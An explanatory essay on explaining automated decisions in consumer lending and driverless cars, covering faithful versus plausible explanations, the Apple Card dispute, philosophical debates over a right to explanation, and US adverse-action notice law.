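# Explaining AI decisions in lending and driverless vehicles: legal requirements, methods and ethical conflicts

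## What counts as an explanation of an automated decision?

An automated decision is one that a computer system reaches by running data through a model. A model is a formula or program, usually built from records of past cases, that turns facts about a new case into an estimate. Lenders use models to estimate who will repay a loan, then decide whether to lend and at what price. Driverless cars use them to estimate where other road users will go, and steer and brake accordingly. Both kinds of decision can seriously harm people, and laws in the United States, Europe and elsewhere increasingly require someone to say why they were made.

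An explanation is an account, given to a person, of why a system produced a particular output. Official bodies disagree on what such an account must contain. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper on financial regulation, collects the competing definitions. US banking agencies define explainability as how an AI approach "uses inputs to produce outputs". The OECD asks that the people affected be able to understand how the outcome came about. An engineer's diagram might meet the US definition, but the OECD's would require something that a refused borrower can follow.

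### From an application to a refusal

Credit scoring is the older of the two cases and the easier to analyse. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the examiners' manual of the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), describes the traditional method in text that dates from 2007. A developer starts with a sample of past accounts, normally at least 1,000 that turned out good, 1,000 that turned out bad and about 750 applicants whom the bank rejected. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have repaid, so the developer has to make assumptions. The developer then searches the available facts about these people, which may number in the hundreds, for the few that best separate good accounts from bad, and assigns points to each possible answer. When someone new applies, software adds up the applicant's points to produce a score, and the lender grants credit only if the score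 is at or above a cut-off.

People make choices at nearly every step. They decide what counts as a "bad" account, and the definition varies by bank. For borrowers with good credit, a common threshold is 90 days or more behind on payments. They also choose the variables, leaving out those the law forbids, such as race. Managers set the cut-off by weighing the revenue from approving more people against the extra losses. Some banks send applications with scores in a middle band to a human reviewer, and staff can override the result in either direction. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators, states that model development "is not purely a technical exercise".

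A refusal therefore depends on both the score, which ranks the applicant against other borrowers, and the cut-off, which reflects how much risk the bank wants to take. Another lender that accepts more risk could approve the same applicant with the same score.

An invented lender makes the arithmetic visible. Its model uses two facts about each applicant. D equals 1 if the applicant's debts are high, and H equals 1 if the applicant's credit history is short; otherwise each is 0. The formula is

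Score = 80 − 15D − 5H − 20DH

and approval needs a score of at least 60. Only four kinds of applicant exist.

| Applicant | D | H | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0 | 0 | 80 | Approve |
| High debts only | 1 | 0 | 65 | Approve |
| Short history only | 0 | 1 | 75 | Approve |
| Both problems | 1 | 1 | 40 | Refuse |

The applicant has both problems, scores 40 and is refused. High debts alone take off 15 points and a short history alone takes off 5, so with only these two penalties the applicant would score exactly 60 and get the loan. The refusal results from the last term of the formula, which takes off a further 20 points only when both problems occur together.

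The lender could truthfully say it refused because of your debts, since without them the score would have been 75. In the same sense, it could truthfully cite your short history or the combination of the two. Dividing the 40 lost points between the two inputs is harder than it looks. Feature attribution methods do this by giving each input a share of the credit or blame for a single output.

### A car that brakes for no visible reason

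Suppose a driverless car brakes hard on a street that looks clear to its passenger. Unlike a loan decision, this one didn't start with an application, and no form lists the relevant facts. The software made the decision in a fraction of a second, among many others about speed and steering.

In a driverless car, three tasks roughly correspond to a lender's path from inputs to score to cut-off. Perception works out what is around the car, prediction estimates where those things will go, and planning picks a manoeuvre. A fault in any of these tasks can produce a jolt that feels the same to a passenger. The *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) that Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, filed with the US road safety regulator lists three possible causes of unexpected braking when a vehicle or cyclist came up fast from behind. The software might mispredict that road user's path, the sensors might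 lose precision because the road user was so close, or the car might respond wrongly to a supposed risk ahead that was unrelated to the road user behind.

It is unclear which braking events need an explanation. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), examined 7,632 occasions when Cruise's software braked hard, according to the document that closed its investigation, *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024). NHTSA selected them by measures such as the rate of deceleration, "without regard to the appropriateness of the braking", so some of the braking may well have been right. It found that Cruise vehicles had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user such as a cyclist. Cruise disputed NHTSA's conclusion, arguing that its cars braked unexpectedly far less often than human drivers do, but it filed the recall.

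Sometimes an investigation does find a specific trigger. Zoox, Amazon's driverless-car company, recalled 258 vehicles in 2025, and one of the two problems it identified involved a cyclist in or near an adjacent crosswalk, as Claims Journal (2025) reported. The cars had braked "unnecessarily hard", in some cases after the software wrongly anticipated a collision, according to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025). A passenger watching only the lane ahead could easily have missed the cyclist.

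### Whole models and single decisions

A global explanation describes how a model behaves in general, while a local explanation accounts for one of its outputs. In the loan example, the formula and its table are a global explanation, and an account of why this applicant scored 40 is a local one. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that developers, validators and regulators mostly need global explanations, and that customers who ask about a credit decision need local ones.

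An explanation of how a system behaves in general does not guarantee an explanation of a single decision, or vice versa. NHTSA spent four years investigating "phantom braking" in Tesla cars with driver-assistance systems, which a human driver supervises. NHTSA or Tesla received about 25,900 reports. Typically, a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds, and the driver saw no vehicle ahead that could have triggered the braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the case with no collisions identified, notes that some of the pattern in Tesla's data was consistent with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. This is a clue about the whole fleet, but a driver could not learn from it why their car slowed down on a given afternoon.

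Explanations also differ in where they come from. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. The invented lender's formula is one example, and a decision tree, which works through a series of if-then questions, is another. A black-box model is one whose calculation is too complex or too secret for the person concerned to follow. Large neural networks are the usual example of complexity. On secrecy, the FDIC warns its examiners that companies selling scoring models are sometimes unwilling to share the formulas even with the banks that buy them.

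For a black-box model, people generally use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. The method might fit a simple model to the complex one's behaviour for inputs close to a single applicant's, or search for the smallest change in the inputs that would have reversed the decision. Such an explanation describes the model from the outside, so unlike the model's own formula, it can misrepresent how the model works.

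Researchers and standards bodies use the key terms inconsistently. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model gave an output and "interpretability" for how, and they point out that the US standards agency NIST does nearly the reverse. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of what the social sciences know about explanation, treats the two words as equivalents. Both properties are also matters of degree. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can keep track of only about seven rules at once, so a decision tree with two hundred branches would be hard to follow even though it is nominally interpretable.

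### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the invented lender writes to its applicant: "We refused your application because your income is too low for the amount you requested." The explanation is clear and plausible, but it is false, because the model has no income input. The applicant might spend a year looking for better-paid work and still get the same 40 points.

The letter is plausible but not faithful. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what drove the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. It can be either without being the other. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for repeatedly confusing the two, and argued that the confusion was dangerous. Their example is a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons that the judge takes to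 be the model's own. Giving the judge persuasive but wrong reasons may be worse than giving none.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not show whether it describes how the model works, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve people's work is no more reliable. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights do not show how the system reached any answer.

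Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also has to be checked. They think no explanation of a complex model can be perfectly faithful, because any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which cases. That seems right, but it requires a way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still treats this measurement as an open problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary from one task or model to another.

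### Explaining a decision and justifying it

A justification gives reasons why a decision was right, and can leave out how it was made. An explanation can be faithful to how a decision was made even if the decision is indefensible. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, gives the example of a post-hoc method reporting that an applicant's age, 55, contributed 40% towards a rejection. If that is accurate, the applicant has an explanation and may well have some basis for a discrimination claim.

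Bad data can also lead to an explanation that is faithful to the model but untrue of the customer. According to the FDIC, if a lender fails to report a customer's credit limit, the scoring model may use the customer's highest past balance instead, making the customer seem to be using nearly all the credit available. "You are using too much of your available credit" would then correctly report what lowered the score, even though it is untrue.

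Writers disagree about how explanation and justification are related. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), drawing on legal scholarship, treats an explanation as one part of a justification, which also includes an argument that the decision was just. The 2017 survey allows a justification that does not describe the actual decision process. Górski argues that, in consumer lending, a legal right to an explanation should include a justification in terms of legal and social norms, because consumers cannot act on a list of weights. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review that includes older rule-based "expert systems", reports that some researchers found people adopted a system more readily when it offered justifications, but it also warns that justifications can drift into persuasion. A bank that may choose its own best argument could justify a decision without mentioning what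 its model did.

The invented lender's formula does not by itself justify the extra 20 points. To justify them, the lender would have to show that people with both high debts and a short history default that much more often than people with only one of the two. It would also have to show that it is fair to hold a short history against someone who is simply young.

### Who is asking

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) separates people who accept a decision as correct and want to change the outcome from people who think the decision was wrong. A refused applicant may belong to either group. The first group wants recourse, a practical ability to obtain a better decision by changing something within their power. A counterfactual explanation suits them because it states what changed inputs would have produced a different decision, such as "with lower debts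 you would have scored 75". It is not much use to an applicant whose debts the lender recorded wrongly. That person needs to see the data and reach someone with the authority to correct it.

In practice, the main users of explanations have been engineers, who want to find faults. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), based on interviews with organisations that use these methods, found that engineers and data scientists mostly used explanations of single decisions to check models before release, and that the people affected by the decisions rarely saw them. Engineers can tolerate an explanation that is cryptic or slightly unreliable, because testing it takes little more than time. Staff who oversee a running system have less leeway. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) describes some who must approve every output before it takes effect and others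 who monitor the system and step in only when something seems wrong.

Bank supervisors care about the portfolio, and they review model risk management, the checks that banks make to limit harm from wrong or misused models. The Federal Reserve guidance covers whether a model's design is sound and whether its predictions match what borrowers later did. Under the guidance, measures of interpretability are one kind of evidence among several. A supervisor could be satisfied with the invented lender's model after seeing that people with both problems default more often, without learning why the lender refused a particular applicant.

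A passenger and a crash investigator want different explanations of what the same car did. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft engineering standard that sets separate levels of transparency for users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. For users, one level calls for a "why did you just do that?" function that answers in speech or text. Investigators get a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and the machine's movements, and at higher levels a record of its main decisions and the reasons for them. A motorcyclist who runs into the back of a braking car has no screen to consult and will probably depend on whatever the investigator can recover.

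*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that the formal documentation regulators and auditors want may conflict with the simplicity users want. The 2019 review argues that a text is an explanation only if it works for a particular person with particular knowledge and goals. This is sensible advice for writing to customers but a risky definition, because the false letter about income would work very well for an applicant who couldn't check it.

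The group drafting the transparency standard faced a similar problem when it debated whether a bare log was enough or whether the machine should put events in context. The objection to context was that it would include the machine's own interpretation of events, which could be wrong or biased. A log of sensor readings is of little use to a passenger, but an investigator who receives only the machine's summary cannot independently check whether it is true.

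## Why should anyone be owed an explanation?

A refused applicant, a passenger and a crash investigator may all want an explanation, but that does not oblige anybody to give them one. Explanations take money and effort, and a duty to provide them may limit which models a company can use. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) borrows a test for rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Because a right restricts what decision-makers may do, it must protect an important and widely shared interest that is under threat. It must also protect that interest better than the alternatives would, without imposing burdens that anyone could reasonably reject.

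Supporters of explanation appeal to several interests: correcting errors, planning one's life, exposing discrimination, holding institutions to account, and being treated as someone who is owed reasons. Each interest calls for a different kind of explanation, and a dispute about a credit card shows how much these explanations can differ.

### The Apple Card complaints

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019, and the bank decided who could have one and on what terms. On 7 November a technology entrepreneur began complaining on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state that treats spouses' property as shared. A customer service agent could not tell him why. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his own limit was ten times his wife's. He added, in a tweet that PaymentsJournal quoted,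 "Hard to get to a human for a correction though." Within days the bank re-examined both couples' files and raised the women's limits to match their husbands'.

The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated whether the bank had discriminated against women. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes a statistical analysis of nearly 400,000 New York applicants, in which women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The department found no evidence of intentional discrimination or of a neutral policy with an unlawfully unequal effect.

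When the regulator asked, the bank could also give reasons for its decision on every person who had complained, such as existing debts, income or missed payments. Spouses who thought of their finances as shared often had different credit histories, for example because the mortgage was in only one name, or because one spouse had several credit cards and the other just one. The bank had not explained any of this to the customers. According to the Department of Financial Services, the law required lenders to explain refusals, but not the amount or terms of the credit they granted. The department concluded that the lack of transparency had caused confusion that the bank could have reduced.

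### Correcting errors and making plans

Vredenburgh bases the right to explanation on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy, which is people's ability to represent their interests to those with power over them and to navigate the rules those in power set. It includes having a say in the rules, correcting mistakes and planning ahead. She thinks this interest is important enough to support a right when an institution is hierarchical and people cannot realistically avoid it. Her example of someone who lacks this ability is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who cannot answer the charge against him or obey the rules because nobody will tell him what they are.

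To correct an error, a person needs to know which facts the decision-maker used. The Department of Financial Services cites a 2013 federal study in which 5% of consumers' credit reports contained errors serious enough to raise their cost of borrowing. An applicant with one of those reports needs to see the wrong entry, which a general description of the scoring model would not reveal.

Sometimes the error is in the rule. Vredenburgh's example is an Australian government system that looked for people who had received too much welfare. It spread each person's yearly income evenly across fortnights. Seasonal workers earn a lot in some fortnights and nothing in others, so the system assumed they had income in fortnights when they had none and sent them mistaken debt notices. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could contest their notices without a detailed explanation of their own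 case.

Knowing about an error is not enough if nobody will fix it. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received denials for "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which signature was missing. An appeal can succeed without an explanation, as it did when the bank behind the Apple Card raised two limits without first giving the couples its reasons. But most customers cannot start a national controversy, and they need some idea of how the bank set their limit to decide whether an appeal is worth making.

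People need information about the future to plan. Vredenburgh would give them the relevant rules and general facts about cause and effect, such as what borrowers can do to become more likely to repay. She prefers this to telling them which inputs would flip the model's output, partly because people who act on these facts should become better credit risks rather than just look like them. The information is also more useful early. A wife who knew from the start that a mortgage in her husband's name would not build her own credit history could have asked to be on it, instead of finding out when she received a low credit limit.

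In June 2020 Apple and the bank introduced a programme that gives some refused applicants step-by-step instructions, such as paying on time and reducing card debt. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had been approved, but the regulator gives no comparison group, so it is unclear how many would have been approved anyway.

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, see value in such advice but point out that it takes the rules as given. It shifts responsibility for a bad outcome from the system's designers to the person affected. An applicant can spend two years building a longer credit history without anyone having to explain why its length should count for so much.

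### Exposing discrimination

The couples who complained about the Apple Card suspected sex discrimination, but an explanation of one decision could not have shown whether they were right. Suppose the bank had immediately told each woman that her limit was low because her credit history was short. That explanation could be true whether the bank treated everyone alike or overlooked short histories in men. Finding out which requires comparing many applicants, as the regulator did.

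Even that comparison was limited to women and men with equivalent credit characteristics, so it could not detect a disadvantage that had already shaped those characteristics. The Department of Financial Services acknowledges that income, assets and credit history often reflect past discrimination, and that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate it.

Explanations become more useful once people have reason to suspect a decision was unfair. Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected for all of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. The score was enough evidence for his family to act on, but Vredenburgh argues that most people could not have used it, because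 they would not have known what the test was meant to measure or whether it did so well. They would have needed the employer's reasons for thinking the score was relevant to the job.

She would use statistics to decide when to demand those reasons. Under US employment law, a company can be required to justify its hiring methods if there is a troubling pattern in whom it hires. This seems sensible, but it depends on somebody collecting the data, because a rejected applicant sees only one case.

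### Judging the rules themselves

Holding an institution to account includes asking whether its rules are good. Selbst and Barocas argue that people cannot judge this from a description of a model. They call a model inscrutable if it is too complex to follow even when someone can inspect it, and nonintuitive if it relies on statistical relationships nobody can make sense of. A simple model can still be nonintuitive. Most explanation methods and most laws deal only with inscrutability.

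One example is a model that predicted complications from pneumonia. Researchers who inspected it found that it associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Anyone with some medical knowledge could tell that something was wrong. Asthma patients had a lower risk because they went to hospital sooner and received more intensive treatment. Inspecting the model exposed the rule, but people needed outside knowledge to recognise the problem. If the model had linked survival to skin cancer instead, even an expert might not have known what to think. Machine learning is valuable largely because it finds patterns that people would not have guessed, so we should expect such puzzling rules.

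People can also find a wrong explanation intuitive. Another well-known model learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background of the photograph. Selbst and Barocas say that while writing about it they disagreed over which animal had appeared in the snow. They suspect the story would have been equally convincing either way.

Selbst and Barocas propose that developers document what they wanted the model to achieve, what constraints they faced, which alternatives they rejected and how the output feeds into decisions. A lender might want to minimise defaults, maximise profit or reach people whom other lenders overlook, and the finished formula may not show which. Someone, not necessarily the applicant, would have to look at the invented lender's records to find out why it penalises the combination of two problems so heavily. Selbst and Barocas would accept public impact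 assessments, or private records disclosed in litigation.

Vredenburgh asks only for a short statement that the affected person can read, giving the relevant rule and the main reasons for it. This is far more accessible than a file of development records. But the lender writes the statement, and can more easily give a respectable reason for a rule it adopted on other grounds than invent development records afterwards.

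### Reasons as a form of respect

People may deserve reasons even if the reasons change nothing. Selbst and Barocas accept that explanation has this inherent value, which they connect with dignity and autonomy. They cite Tom Tyler's finding that people may accept a proceeding as fair, even when they lose, if they are treated properly. However, they set this justification aside because it gives little guidance on what kind of explanation to provide or how much accuracy to give up for it.

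It does provide some guidance, because an explanation that respects the recipient has to be faithful. The invented lender's false letter about low income might make an applicant feel well treated, but the lender would have deceived them. The Department of Financial Services thought that quicker reviews would have given Apple Card customers "a greater sense of fair treatment". A company can create that sense with a courteous letter, even if the letter is false.

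In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that decision-makers owe people proper consideration, both in forming beliefs about them and in acting on those beliefs, and that automated systems sometimes lead decision-makers to violate this duty. If that is right, an explanation sent afterwards cannot repair the wrong. A bank would have to consider what it owes applicants earlier, when it chooses the model.

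### Whether this adds up to a right

Vredenburgh still has to show that the burden is tolerable, and she presents a dilemma. A simple explanation may leave out what matters, while a detailed one may be usable only by people who can pay for an expert. Tailoring explanations to each person would help, but it would burden decision-makers too much. She concludes that decision-makers should provide a high-level description of their rules, and that people should have access to free experts, much as welfare claimants have caseworkers. These experts could also notice patterns across many cases. She would prohibit systems that impose serious harms or withhold things people are entitled to when those people have no chance of understanding how to satisfy the rules.

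High-level descriptions may be less informative than she hopes. "High debts and a short credit history lower your score" accurately describes the invented lender's formula. From it, the refused applicant learns which facts count, but not that fixing either one would be enough to get the loan. A free expert could explain this only with more access to the model.

By Vredenburgh's standards, the Apple Card complainants don't have an especially strong claim to an explanation. They generally had good access to credit elsewhere, so they had less at stake than someone who depends on a single lender. She also thinks personalised explanations matter less where lenders use a variety of criteria.

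In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reject the right altogether. They agree that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support anything as weighty as a right. They also see no good reason to require more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies based on social or natural science. The Apple Card case partly supports their view, since the charge of discrimination was answered with statistics and a faster appeal would have resolved some other complaints. However, they set a higher bar than Vredenburgh, who needs to show only that explanations protect people better than the alternatives, not that nothing else would work.

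Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) challenge the idea that self-advocacy supports a general right to explanation. An explanation helps people advocate for themselves only if it is true and can be independently checked. But in some decisions, the criteria can only be discovered along the way. They argue that requiring such explanations in these cases would make the decisions worse, whether people or machines make them. They would require full explanations only where legality, fairness or trust calls for them.

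It is unclear how much of ordinary lending this covers. A lender decides what counts as a bad account before it builds a model, even if it then uses data to find which facts predict one. How much explanation requirements reduce accuracy is an empirical question.

### Are machines held to a higher standard?

In 2019 Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan argued that critics of opaque AI often overlook that people are not transparent either. A loan officer may take to a well-dressed applicant within seconds, approve the loan and later cite the applicant's income, sincerely believing that income decided it. Institutions accept such reasons every day, even though they may not match the process that produced the decision. If a machine's decisions can be explained with reasons of the same quality, it is hard to see why institutions should require more.

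Zerilli and colleagues support a right to the kind of explanation people normally give one another, such as which factors weighed most heavily or what would have needed to be different for the outcome to change. Judges aren't expected to explain a sentence in terms of brain activity, and Zerilli and colleagues object to similar demands to see a model's inner workings, particularly when those demands would keep better decision tools out of use.

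Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, replies that human and AI opacity differ. Human blind spots are fairly stable and similar across people, so others know roughly what to expect. AI systems learn from different data, change quickly and may fail in unfamiliar ways. Hill's worries range from models finding new ways to discriminate and to hide it, to an AI destroying humanity. His reply is stronger for a large neural network than for a scorecard, which may well be more predictable than any loan officer. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard, and specify two kinds of situation that call for one.

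Scale is another difference. A loan officer's prejudice affects the people that officer sees, and colleagues may judge differently. A faulty model makes the same mistake about everyone with the same facts, as the Australian system did with seasonal workers. Zerilli and colleagues answer that some people's decisions also affect millions, as a supreme court's do, and that standards should depend on the stakes, regardless of who or what decides. By that principle, a model that handles a million applications should face stricter demands than an officer who handles a few hundred. Uniformity also makes a model easier to check, because a regulator can test it on a huge number of cases, while testing hundreds of officers with different habits would be much harder.

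A machine may also leave people with nobody to question. A loan officer can answer a follow-up, notice a misunderstanding and reconsider. To the related complaint that nobody can punish an algorithm, Zerilli and colleagues respond that algorithms don't need the threat of punishment to behave well, but that doesn't help someone with a question. Replacing the model with a person would not necessarily help either. The first Apple Card complainant reached a person who knew nothing, when he needed someone who could see the reasons and had the authority to act on them. A bank can employ such people whatever model it uses.

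### Reliability without understanding

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that, at least in medicine, proven reliability can matter more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. Convincing explanations have also done serious harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations because of a theory that removing more breast tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, which clinical trials eventually showed was false. Where knowledge of causes is this incomplete, London prefers careful tests of whether something works to a plausible account of why. He would restrict each medical AI system to the tasks on which it had passed such tests, and compare it with existing practice before doctors relied on it.

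London reads the pneumonia example differently from Selbst and Barocas. The model was correct that asthma patients died less often, given the care they received. It would have been dangerous only if a hospital had used it to decide who needed that care. London concludes that users must test a model for the exact job they give it, while Selbst and Barocas would want records of what that job was. In both positions, the formula alone cannot show whether the model is fit for use. Blackman, who reviewed the medical debate in 2025, found the case against autonomous black-box systems compelling, but not the case against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

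London's argument carries over fairly well to driverless cars. Passengers and manufacturers both want to avoid crashes, and a long record of safe driving could reasonably reassure a passenger more than an explanation of the software would. Investigators would still need to know what caused a particular crash.

This argument applies less well to lending. A doctor and a patient usually want the same outcome, but a lender can profit from an accurate model that treats some borrowers unfairly. Reliability is also harder to prove in lending. A clinical trial can follow both the patients who receive a treatment and those who do not, but a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

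## What must US lenders explain?

US law has required lenders to tell applicants why they were refused since the 1970s, when loan officers and paper scorecards made most lending decisions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 at first prohibited discrimination only by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added other grounds, including race, religion, national origin and age, and required lenders to state their reasons for a refusal. The Senate committee behind the amendment expected lenders to discriminate less if they knew they would have to explain themselves. It also wanted applicants to learn where their credit was weak and to be able to correct false information a lender had relied on. Almost half a century later, Vredenburgh argued for a right to explanation on the basis of much the same interests.

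Banks must also show supervisors that their models are sound. The duty to explain decisions to applicants has barely changed since 1976, but since 2025 federal agencies have withdrawn or rewritten much of the related guidance. In 2026 they also narrowed the range of discrimination claims that a lender's stated reason can support.

### The notice to a refused applicant

Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. A lender that refuses must send an adverse action notice containing either the specific reasons or an offer to supply them. An applicant who receives only the offer has 60 days to request the reasons, and the lender then has 30 days to reply. A lender that closes an individual customer's account or worsens its terms must also send a notice within 30 days.

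A lender that makes a counteroffer, such as a smaller loan than the applicant wanted, must send the notice only if the applicant does not accept, and has 90 days to do so. This helps explain why the Apple Card complainants, who had accepted the bank's offers, had no legal right to reasons.

The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, they must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, so the law requires an explanation to be faithful, not just plausible. The law sets no fixed number of reasons, but the commentary advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help. Lenders may use any of several methods to identify the reasons behind a score.

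The invented lender refused an applicant who had high debts and a short credit history. Here is how some possible notices would fare.

| Stated reason | Acceptable? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "You did not reach our minimum score." | No | Regulation B specifically rules this out |
| "You do not meet our internal standards." | No | Regulation B specifically rules this out |
| "Your income is too low for the amount you requested." | No | The model has no income input |
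| "Your debts are too high." | Doubtful | It omits the short history, without which the applicant would have passed |
| "Level of debt; length of credit history." | Yes | It names both factors that the model scored against the applicant |

The acceptable notice doesn't state that the credit history was too short. It doesn't have to, because the commentary lets a lender name a factor without describing how or why it counted against the applicant. The lender can also leave out that solving either problem would have been enough.

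Lenders must disclose a reason even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary's example is a scoring system that penalises the age of an applicant's car. Selbst and Barocas call this kind of rule nonintuitive, and Regulation B does not require lenders to justify it to the applicant.

An applicant who thinks a lender has broken these rules can sue for damages. Lenders must keep the application, the information they used to evaluate it and a copy of the notice for 25 months. An examiner or a court can compare the stated reasons with these records, but the applicant sees only the notice.

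### The score and the credit report

Most lenders buy information about applicants from companies such as Equifax and Experian, which compile reports on people's borrowing. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 governs these reports. When a report contributes to a refusal, the lender must identify the company that supplied it, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes. The lender must also say that this company did not make the decision, and that the applicant has 60 days to request a free copy of the report and can dispute any errors in it.

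If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the number, the range of possible scores and the key factors that lowered this person's score, in order of importance. The law caps the list at four factors, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries.

Key factors differ from the principal reasons required by Regulation B because they explain a score that another company calculated, which may be only one input to the lender's decision. Suppose an applicant has a mediocre credit score because of some late payments, but the lender refuses the loan because the monthly instalments would take up too much of the applicant's income. Ordinary credit scores do not use income, so the letter would have to list late payments as a key factor in the score and insufficient income as a reason for the refusal. The commentary on Regulation B states that lenders cannot substitute the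 key factors for the principal reasons. An applicant who reads the letter quickly could easily conclude that paying bills on time would be enough to get the loan.

The applicant's rights also depend on where the lender got its information. PYMNTS gives the example of rental history. If a consumer reporting company supplied it, the lender has to name that company in the notice. If the landlord supplied it directly, the Act requires the lender to disclose only the nature of the information, and only if the applicant asks in writing within 60 days. Either way, Regulation B requires the lender to list rental history if it was a principal reason for its decision.

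Borrowers who get worse terms because of their credit report have a weaker right to an explanation. The lender must generally either notify them that the report affected their terms or send all applicants their credit scores. Neither document shows how the lender used the score to set the interest rate.

### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

Congress wrote these rules before lenders used machine learning. Lenders later had models whose decisions were hard to explain, and it was unclear whether they could use them. In Circular 2022-03, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, told lenders that they could not use a complex model if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model was no defence.

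The CFPB also warned that because post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, a lender must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. With this warning, the CFPB came close to telling lenders that they could not use some black-box models.

Regulation B comes with sample notices on which lenders can tick common reasons, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB warned lenders not to tick the nearest match when the real reason was something else. If a model marked an applicant down for their profession, a notice about insufficient income would probably break the law. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender should identify the kind of shop or purchase that counted against them.

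The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The other documents included a 2022 opinion on unfavourable changes to existing credit accounts and two opinions on credit reporting, one about companies that match records to people by name alone and the other about people's access to their own files.

The withdrawals did not change the statute or the notice rule, because circulars only interpret the law. Neither has an exception for complicated models, so a lender that cannot work out its reasons still cannot send a lawful notice. The warning about ticking the nearest box also remains in an appendix to Regulation B, which gives the example of a lender that rejects all credit references from finance companies. That lender must say so, and may not simply tick a box about insufficient references.

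Lenders no longer have an official position to rely on about how accurate a post-hoc explanation must be. A lender could now argue that an approximate method is accurate enough, and no current CFPB statement would contradict it. The withdrawal of that position may also have led lenders to expect less enforcement.

### What a true reason can prove

A CFPB rule of 22 April 2026 changed what applicants can do with an honest notice. Under the rule, Regulation B has not recognised liability for disparate impact since 21 July 2026. A policy has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than others without an adequate business justification. US discrimination law distinguishes this from disparate treatment, intentionally treating people differently because of a trait such as race or sex. Opponents are challenging the rule in court.

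The legal disagreement is about what Congress meant. The Act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" the listed traits, and the CFPB argues that these words cover intent and do not mention effects. For decades, Regulation B had stated that the Act also covered effects. It cited the Act's legislative history, in which Congress referred to Supreme Court employment cases that had allowed claims based on effects.

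Suppose the invented lender receives 1,000 applications from women and 1,000 from men, and that 300 of the women and 100 of the men have both high debts and a short credit history. The lender refuses all of these applicants, which is 30% of the women and 10% of the men. It sends each of them the same accurate notice, which lists level of debt and length of credit history.

Under the old rule, that notice could help a woman refused credit to start a case by telling her which factors to challenge. If she obtained the figures, she could argue that the formula had a disparate impact. The lender would then have to show that the formula served a legitimate business need. Even if it did, she could win by showing that another formula would meet the need about as well with a smaller gap between women and men. The extra 20-point penalty for having both problems would be an obvious part of the formula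 to challenge.

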